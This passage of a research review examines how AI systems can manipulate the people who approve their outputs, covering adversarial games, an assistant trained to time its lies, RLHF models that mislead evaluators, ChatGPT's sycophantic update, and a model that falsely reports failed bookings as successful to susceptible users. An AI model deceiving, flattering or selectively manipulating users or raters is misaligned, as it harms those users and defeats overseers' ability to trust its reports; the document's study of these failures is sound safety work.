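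The 139 people who saw shapes in orders chosen by the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the 770 people who saw them in random order. The random-order group had failed to hold back more often later in the session, and the adversary moved rare shapes towards the end. It did not put them all there, probably because players would then have needed to stay alert for only a short stretch.

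These errors are clearer cases of bad inputs than the choice between squares, because the player would agree that she shouldn't have pressed. The effect is much smaller, though, at about two extra errors in 350 responses. The analysis included only people with fewer than 32 errors, so it describes fairly attentive players. The comparison group had played earlier, to supply data for the surrogate, so some of the difference might come from having recruited different people. The direction of the result is still worrying for anyone who screens long queues for rare problems, because whoever controls the order of the queue may be able to raise the number of misses without changing the items.

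The third game is about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player, as investor, receives 20 units of play money, each worth a cent, and chooses how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee can return any part of it. The researchers first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that repaid at random. They generally invested more after a generous repayment, so a greedy trustee has to return some money to be sent more.

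One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played trustee to 209 people. It repaid generously at first and then sharply cut its repayments. If someone invested very little in an early round, it might return as much as 75% of the tripled sum to encourage her. In the last round, when it had nothing more to gain from her trust, it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the random trustee had. The researchers trained a second adversary to make the two sides' total earnings equal, and with 155 people it left a smaller gap than either of the other trustees. If a player invested 10 of her 20 units, it typically returned around 30% of the tripled sum, leaving each side with roughly 20.

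The greedy trustee made no promises, but its early repayments gave the player a reason to expect it to keep repaying her. She could not tell whether it was generous or was repaying her to attract larger investments later. An approver makes the same inference when she relaxes her checks because a system has done well for a month.

### What carried over from the model to people

In the two-square game, the researchers compared how well each adversary worked on the model it was trained against and on other targets. They had also trained an adversary against a surrogate of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and more often chooses the option with the higher estimate.

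| Adversary trained to exploit | Tried on | Share of choices that went to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | The same model | 76.4% |
| Model of people | 157 new people | 70% |
| Model of Q-learning | The Q-learning algorithm itself | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learning | Model of people | 58.1% |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learning | 55.2% |

Measured from the even split of 50%, the effect on real people was about three quarters of the effect on the model. The adversary built for Q-learning had less than a third of that effect on the model of people. A few early rewards on the target were enough to keep Q-learning choosing it for half the session, while the adversary for people relied on more elaborate timing. Nobody tried the Q-learning adversary on people, so the 58.1% is only a prediction. Dan and Loewenstein had seen a similar drop in simulation, where schedules designed for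 the wrong model of the chooser produced a bias of only 52 to 53%. An attacker therefore needs a model that resembles people in the right respects, and a textbook theory of learning may not be close enough.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that people did slightly better than the model because they came from a different pool of players. Another likely reason is that the adversary partly exploited the surrogate's errors by pushing it into situations that ordinary players had rarely reached, where it had little data. The researchers tried to limit this by using networks with no more than ten internal units. They also proposed testing the adversary on people, retraining the surrogate on the results and repeating, and conjectured that this would often converge on the desired behaviour. If so, the gap between 76.4% and 70% gives little lasting protection against an attacker who can keep trying.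 The same question of transfer arises for images optimised on neural networks, and for reward models, which are surrogates for human raters.

Much richer surrogates now exist, such as Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained further on records of psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that Centaur predicts new participants better than models designed for particular kinds of task, and that it also works on tasks outside its training data. An attacker might therefore need fewer records of the specific decision he wants to influence. Centaur's makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about that view. The dispute matters to an attacker because a model that predicts ordinary choices well for reasons unlike people's own is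 likely to fail in the unusual situations that a search for weaknesses leads to.

### An AI teammate that chose when to lie

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, applied a similar method to groups deciding how far to trust an AI assistant. They recruited 75 university students in 25 teams of three. In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a trivia question separately, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. Each team earned the points it had given to whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the last fifteen, the researchers let it choose when to lie, without telling the students.

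The assistant planned its lies using a model of the team's trust. For twelve teams, the model was a psychological formula in which trust in a teammate depends on the number of right answers (n_s) and wrong answers (n_f) so far. The average trust is (1 + w_s·n_s) / (2 + w_s·n_s + w_f·n_f), where w_s and w_f set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both weights are 1, a teammate with seven right answers and three wrong ones gets 8/12, or about 0.67. For the other thirteen teams, the model was a small neural network fitted to data from the game. In both versions, each lie reduced the team's trust in the assistant and so weakened later lies. When the assistant lied, it backed the wrong answer of the team's most accurate member, so that the students heard the error from two sources they had reason to believe.

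The version with the neural network significantly lowered the teams' scores (p < 0.01). The version with the formula had a result too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.12), although the paper's abstract describes both as effective. The main comparison was between the first ten rounds and the last fifteen, so tiredness or a change in the questions could have affected the results. The study also had no assistant that lied at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the timing of the lies and how much from the wrong answers themselves. The neural network did more harm than the formula (p < 0.05), which suggests that timing mattered, unless the neural network also lied more often.

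The students gave the assistant fewer points as its errors mounted, but by then it had already lowered their scores. They did not learn to rely more on their best player. When the researchers gave the same records and chat logs to four language models and asked them to divide the points, the attack lowered the models' scores too. Replacing the students with an AI judge would not have solved the problem, at least with the models of early 2025.

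### From small games to serious approvals

All these experiments gave the adversary unusually favourable conditions. It controlled the rewards, the order of events or a teammate's answers for a whole session, and the players had no warning of this. The online players earned 40 cents plus, in two of the games, a cent for each reward or unit, so they had little reason to be careful. They also began the two-square game with no reason to prefer either side. A bank official who confirms a transfer usually knows something about the customer, can telephone a colleague and will be in trouble if she is wrong. The 70% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an attacker could steer her.

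Speed of feedback may matter as much as the stakes. In the two-square game, the trust game and the trivia game, players learned the result of each choice almost at once, and the adversary used what had happened so far to shape the next turn. Musaffar and colleagues think their attack would be largely ineffective in real settings because it needs prompt and accurate information about who was right. But they also suspect that the harm could be greater where people get no immediate feedback, since slow feedback hinders the approver too. The students withdrew some trust only because they saw the assistant's errors after every round, and an official who learns of a bad decision months later can't do that.

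The games most resemble approval work that is repetitive and takes little effort per item, such as rating chatbot answers or clearing a queue of alerts. In this work, one system may supply everything the approver sees for hours, and she may spend only a few seconds on each item. Direct evidence on weightier decisions is hard to get because experimenters can't ethically manipulate people into real losses. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a randomised trial with 233 participants, studied financial and emotional decisions but used hypothetical scenarios to protect participants from real risk.

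## Language models trained to win human approval

Dezfouli and colleagues built their adversaries to exploit people, but training on human approval can have a similar effect even when everyone involved wants an honest result. In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes this as tricking the evaluators.

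Nobody had taught the robot about cameras. It moved randomly at first, and the evaluators preferred the clips that looked closest to success. A hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it from a single viewpoint, and putting the hand in front is presumably easier. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. Like two-factor authentication at the hospital, this fix changed the implementation without trying to change the people.

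That repair was easy because anyone who looked from the side could see what had gone wrong. But an evaluator may have to read the whole of a long story to catch a false claim about it.

### Correctness, approval and the training proxy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes language models more convincing without making them more correct. They distinguished three rewards. The true reward, R*, is whether an answer is right, as experts with unlimited time would judge it. The human reward, R^human, is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward, R^train, is an automatic stand-in for that verdict and the only one of the three that training directly increases. Developers hope that R* will rise with it, but the model may find outputs that raise R^train and not R*. If the stand-in has the same weaknesses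 as human judges, R^human will rise too, and the model will appear to have improved.

The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks. In the question-answering task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a question about it, then chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

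For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's results correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49, so passing the two easiest tests predicted approval better than being correct did.

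The evaluators were 35 freelancers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The programmers could run the code and write their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether a model had produced them before or after RLHF.

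| | Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about arguments | Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the case shown in the table's left-hand column, evaluators accepted about two in five wrong answers before training and about two in three after it.

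After RLHF, the evaluators in the same column were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points, while approval rose by only 6.0. With correctness nearly flat, this means that the arguments led them to reject more right answers as well as accept more wrong ones.

People used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after RLHF, so the average wasn't driven by a few gullible people. When the researchers trained the model on R* instead of the stand-ins, correctness improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the stand-ins,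 rather than training in general, caused the problem.

### How the outputs became more convincing

Before RLHF, the question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot. It might defend answer A and then recommend B, or invent evidence unrelated to its choice. After RLHF, it kept to one answer, picked out passages that seemed to support that answer, and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

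Before RLHF, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although training had never used those tests. In one example, only the program written after RLHF got past the evaluator, even though it passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier program passed 58.3%. The code was also harder to read after RLHF, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow it relied on their tests, which the model had become good at passing. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

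Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the flawed programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Similar probes had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector that works on a model deliberately trained to misbehave may therefore miss the same behaviour when it arises unintentionally.

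### The dispute over the question-answering result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the earlier paper's question-answering experiment and found that the model had learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They had planned to build on that paper, but ended up searching its code for the cause.

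They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its length. When they used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the shortened passages, it rated 86 to 88% of them as insufficient to settle the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The model in training therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and because the reward model couldn't check whether an answer was right, the model in training could raise its score only by sounding right.

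Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment for the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. They define reward hacking as the training reward rising while correctness falls, so they count this as the end of it. That definition seems a little generous. Wen and colleagues complained that models become more convincing without becoming more correct, and a run in which the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance arguably still fits that complaint.

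In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with an online version of their critique, the original team defended the missing passage as deliberate. They argued that a person with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier experiments had also used judges who couldn't read the whole text. They added that smaller companies shorten inputs because they lack computing power, and that nothing in the team's own training had rewarded deceiving people. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations, and that the 2024 paper mentioned neither the shortening nor the missing passage. A reader who commented on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another posting of the critique, objected that later papers had cited the result as misalignment arising naturally.

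The critics make the stronger case that this was not a standard pipeline, since a developer who noticed that the reward model couldn't see the text would fix it. But they didn't repeat the human study, and we still need to explain why people who had the whole passage in front of them for three minutes accepted many more wrong answers. Nor did anyone measure how convincing the repaired model's errors are. That model is still wrong 28% of the time, and the false positive rate is calculated only from those wrong answers.

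The two sets of results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Selection for approval mostly favours persuasion when right answers are rare or the judge can't recognise them, as the expression e/(e + h) implies, but being right becomes the easier way to score when the judge can read the passage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, similarly treats the gap between a proxy and its target as something to measure in each case, not as an inevitable result of more training.

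The programming result has held up better and is the more persuasive half of the paper, although it depends on only ten evaluators and its statistical support is weak (p = 0.049). The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

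### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can teach a system to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial products, though with feedback from users rather than paid raters. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, which it supplied. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw enough of a problem to change the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began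 restoring the previous version.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found this explanation thin. He preferred OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

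According to the fuller account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

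The update scored well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Some of the experts who talked to the model at length reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

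The trial with users was very unlikely to produce a different result. In its trials, OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and asks users which of two answers they prefer, among other things. It had trained the update partly on the same kind of clicks, so an answer that won undeserved approval in training would probably win it again in the trial. A larger trial would have repeated the error with more people. The experts' impressions were better evidence because they came from a different way of collecting human judgements, in which people who knew OpenAI's written principles for the model spent a long time with it and reported in their own words.

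OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so the clicks may have mattered less than the other changes. Whether the flattering answers were bad inputs in the strict sense also depends on what the people who clicked would have said on reflection, and nobody asked them. Still, complaints began within days, which suggests that answers that please people in a single exchange can annoy or alarm them soon afterwards.

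The company promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. Being able to block a release despite good user trials is arguably the most important change, because the final decision no longer depends on users' judgement, which had failed.

### Why training increases agreement

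Sycophancy remained an active problem in 2026. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues that found it even in leading systems. Shapira and colleagues note that, unusually, sycophancy often gets worse during the stage of training meant to improve models' behaviour. Earlier evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) causes this was mostly observational, so they worked out when to expect it.

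Their analysis starts from an idealised version of RLHF. Training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose that a user states something false and that, before training, the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. If every agreeing response earns half a point more than every correction, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.5β). The share of agreeing responses rises to 29% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 4, although the reward model's bias is the same in both cases.

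Gentle training changes the share of agreeing responses by approximately β × p(1 − p) × d, where p is that share before training and d is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of corrections. Because of the factor p(1 − p), gentle training has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with a false claim, so a confident, well-informed base model gives some protection. If d is negative, gentle training makes the model less sycophantic.

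Stronger training can turn a decrease in sycophancy into an increase. As the training strength β grows, the highest-scoring responses dominate, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh corrections that score better on average. Yano and colleagues found the same pattern in best-of-n sampling, where responses from the group with the wider spread of scores are eventually selected more often as n grows. A developer who finds less sycophancy in a lightly trained model can't assume that more training will reduce it further.

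Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and caused drift in every configuration they tried. They trace the gaps to raters who prefer answers that affirm what the user already believes. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy rising above its level before training. This leaves any sycophancy the model started with. The remedy also seems to require someone to know when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right does no harm.

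### Manipulating only the people it works on

Agreement is a fairly mild way to win approval. Half a year before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training on thumbs-up clicks might produce if some users rewarded behaviour worse than agreement. (Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues.) The study used other language models to simulate the users. Testing on real people would have been expensive and, given the subjects, probably unethical.

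The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their conversations. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who marked especially good and bad conversations, and the researchers trained it to produce more of the good kind and fewer of the bad. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with any view. When users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings.

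The booking conversations most resemble the robot hand case. In one, a user asked the model to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure earned poor feedback, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

So far, every simulated user had rewarded the bad behaviour, which is a strong assumption. The researchers relaxed it for conversations resembling therapy, making most users reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement of whatever harmful thing they wanted to do. The model also saw a short description of each user that hinted whether the person was independent or easily led. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise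 the others properly. The details of the description mattered little as long as something distinguished the two groups.

Training for approval rewards a model for telling users apart. A model that treated everyone alike would do best to behave well, since bad advice would please two users in a hundred and put off the other 98. By giving bad advice only to those two, a model can please all 100. The sender of a phishing email doesn't know which employee will click, but this model learned which users would welcome bad advice from what they had revealed about themselves.

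Harm aimed at so few people is hard to notice. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, because those tests contain no signs that a user is susceptible. Written reasoning also did little to reveal the harm. When the researchers had a similarly trained model think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

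The researchers tried two remedies, and neither fully worked. When they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, the model did better on the standard tests, but its harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations barely changed. This may be worse than doing nothing, since it hides the problem. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that looked harmful before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it led the model to stop lying about successful bookings and instead talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

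Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't peculiar to one small Llama model. The serious limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiments show what training does with such users, but not how many real users resemble them. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough to produce the behaviour, which is fair for the therapy conversations, where they tested it. They admit that the conversations about risky choices were unrealistic.

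Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can use only weaknesses that many raters share. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' human study as evidence that models can exploit paid raters too, but the doubts about the question-answering experiment make that evidence weaker than it looked in 2024.

### Weaknesses inherited from raters

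A model that predicts or imitates human ratings also learns the raters' mistakes, because its training data does not mark them as mistakes. For example, raters may prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one even if the confident answer is false. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies authoritative tone and formatting as features that optimisation exploits because they reliably won human approval.

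The programming experiment comes closest to showing the whole process. Evaluators relied on a few simple tests, the researchers built this habit into the training reward, and the resulting programs then got past the tests that real evaluators wrote. However, the researchers wrote the weakness into the reward by hand instead of letting a reward model learn it from ratings. Shapira and colleagues address that missing step in theory, showing which bias in raters' comparisons makes a learned reward favour agreement.

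Other faults come from the learning process, and no rater shares them. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Paulus and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The resulting summaries had high scores but were barely readable. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons, and finds that they often choose the better answer on unsound grounds. As judged by another AI model, this happened at rates of 37 to 62% for one reward model and 20 to 40% for another, depending on the benchmark. The paper suggests that models in training then amplify whatever irrelevant cues the reward model relied on.

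A developer can tell the two kinds of fault apart by showing the high-scoring output to new people under the original conditions. If they reject it, the error is the reward model's own, and their ratings will help to correct it. If they accept it but change their minds when given more time or information, the reward model has learned the error from people. A developer who glances at a few outputs will notice unreadable summaries but may miss a well-argued falsehood, because developers, as Wen and colleagues note, can be misled in the same way as raters.

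An error that begins in the machine can end up exploiting a human weakness, as happened with the blind reward model in the question-answering experiment. The experiment's design kept the passage from the reward model, though the evaluators could read it. Without the passage, the model could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded, and the arguments selected in that way convinced people too.

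The usual measurements may not reveal either kind of fault. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare pieces of text, then secretly swapped their recorded preferences. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Raters might well not object if a faulty screen recorded the opposite of what they chose, even when shown the record. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed accuracy on the standard test, which checks whether the model ranks the better of two answers higher. This is probably because a moderate number of swapped labels narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad answers without reversing their order.

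Many developers now use AI models in place of human raters, and so inherit different weaknesses. Wu tested fifteen language models acting as judges by swapping their choices for ones they hadn't made. The models noticed nearly every swap while their earlier reasoning was in view, apparently by matching the text. Once Wu removed that reasoning, they missed more than half of the swaps, and under explicit social pressure nearly all of them accepted the swapped choice.

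## Arguments and explanations that persuade when they should not

In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, a reward model that couldn't check arguments gave higher rewards to those that sounded right. In a 2016 essay, Christiano wrote that he expected other people's arguments to make someone's beliefs more accurate on the whole. But he worried that systems more intelligent than people might produce "unreasonably compelling" arguments, which convince people without giving them good reason to be convinced. In the extreme case, such arguments could lead people to adopt almost any position.

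### Christiano's test

Good and bad arguments can feel equally convincing, so Christiano's test depends on how an argument convinced someone. Something has gone wrong if she would not think it should have convinced her once she fully understood how it did.

Suppose a plumber tells a homeowner that her boiler is dangerous and shows her the crack in it. She may later learn that he earns a commission on new boilers, but the crack is still a good reason to replace hers, so his argument passes. Suppose instead that an estate agent shows a buyer two overpriced houses before the one he wants to sell, which then looks cheap. Everything she saw was real, but once she knows why he chose the first two houses, she won't think they should have influenced her. The third house may still be worth its price, since a belief can be true even when someone holds it for bad reasons.

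Christiano's version of the test includes knowing who made the argument, and this matters more as the source becomes more skilled. Suppose an adviser argues for whatever he is told to, and his listener can't check his reasoning and can only notice whether it convinces her. If he can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and she starts out undecided, a convincing case should raise her confidence in the claim to 75% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). If a more skilled adviser can also make a convincing case for 90% of false claims, her confidence should stay at 50%. A listener who trusts her sense of conviction as much as before will therefore make more mistakes with the more skilled adviser.

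The test is hard to apply because nobody fully understands their own reasoning. Automating it is even harder, because a filter would have to distinguish a patient attempt to convert someone to an ideology from an ordinary conversation about morality, and Dai couldn't see how it would do that.

Christiano also described a kind of argument that might wrongly pass the test. It convinces someone, still seems convincing when she examines how it convinced her, still seems convincing when she examines that second judgement, and so on. He struggled to think of a plausible example that was clearly wrong, and wasn't sure such an argument would count as a flaw at all. An argument that survives every review is close to what people mean by a good argument. But if a false argument of this kind exists, more reflection won't expose it.

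### A changed belief, a false belief and a wrong approval

An engineer has to decide whether to reopen a bridge to lorries. A consultant's report raises her confidence that the bridge is safe from 40% to 80%. Her belief is now more accurate if the bridge is safe. If it is unsafe, she now holds a false belief, but no lorry is in danger until she signs the order. She might still refuse to sign because the rules require a load test first. She might also doubt the bridge but sign because her manager has threatened her job, in which case she would approve wrongly without holding a false belief.

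Experiments on persuasion usually measure only one of these outcomes, and a large effect on one may be a poor predictor of effects on the others. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, make a similar point about attacks on AI models, which do harm only if the wrong output affects the final decision. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use the models. The search relied partly on keywords and automatic comparison of abstracts, so it may have missed some.

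### Persuasion when nobody scores truth

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly AI systems and human persuaders changed people's beliefs, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table gives each group's effect relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

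| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone argued for, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

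The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI mostly did what debaters do, but much more of it, and these results give no sign that it had found a strange weakness in human reasoning like the image in *Snow Crash*. This is only partly reassuring for someone who approves an AI system's work, because usually nothing limits how much the system can write.

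False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. These findings are all correlational. An automated system also did the fact-checking, and its mistakes may have hidden some of the participants' ability to notice falsehoods.

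These experiments measured how far participants moved towards an assigned position, so a misleading argument earned the same credit as a sound one if both moved someone equally far. Many policy positions also aren't simply true or false. We therefore can't infer from the AI's lead over world champions how many participants ended up with a false belief, or how many of its arguments would fail Christiano's test. People can legitimately change their minds after hearing more good reasons, but a participant who learned that false claims had moved her as much as true ones would presumably want to reverse at least part of the change.

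In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. This was a large effect on behaviour, but nothing suggests that the donors made a mistake.

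Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. This fading limits how much one conversation can change public opinion. It offers less protection when a single approval has immediate consequences, because an official's later doubts don't reverse a bank transfer.

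The participants had little at stake, as in Dezfouli and colleagues' games, so an approver who is accountable for her decision might be harder to persuade. But she might know less than the AI about what she is approving, and then she would have little basis for resisting a long list of claims.

### When the explanation changes and the recommendation doesn't

Many AI tools give reasons with their recommendations so that users can judge when to rely on them. Li and Yin tested whether someone who controls only the reasons can control the user's decision in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants predicted people's incomes, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether texts were biased or toxic. For each case, they saw an AI's prediction and scores showing how much each detail, such as a defendant's age or previous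 crimes, had supposedly counted for or against it. The researchers changed the scores but not the predictions.

Like Dezfouli and colleagues, they worked out the manipulation on surrogates. They fitted the surrogates, one for each task, to the decisions of 272 people who had seen ordinary explanations, some with scores removed or exaggerated. The researchers then adjusted the scores until the surrogate predicted that a person would probably make the decision they wanted. The scores still had to support the AI's prediction overall, so that an explanation wouldn't openly contradict the recommendation beside it. The surrogates predicted people's decisions correctly only 65% to 79% of the time.

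In the hostile version, the researchers tried to bias participants towards predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and towards predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Altogether, 310 people saw manipulated scores and 603 saw scores from one of two standard methods, LIME or SHAP. Each person judged 15 cases.

The manipulation made people's mistakes less fair. In the income and reoffending tasks, it widened the gap between groups in how often people wrongly predicted a high income or a new offence (p < 0.05). In the task on biased texts, it widened the gap between Republican and Democratic texts in how often people missed bias (p < 0.01). The evidence from the task on toxic texts was weaker (p < 0.1). Li and Yin used two measures of fairness in each of the four tasks, so they had eight chances to find an effect, and the p-values don't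 measure how many decisions changed. The study is good evidence that explanations alone can steer decisions, but it can't be used to predict how far they would steer a particular approver.

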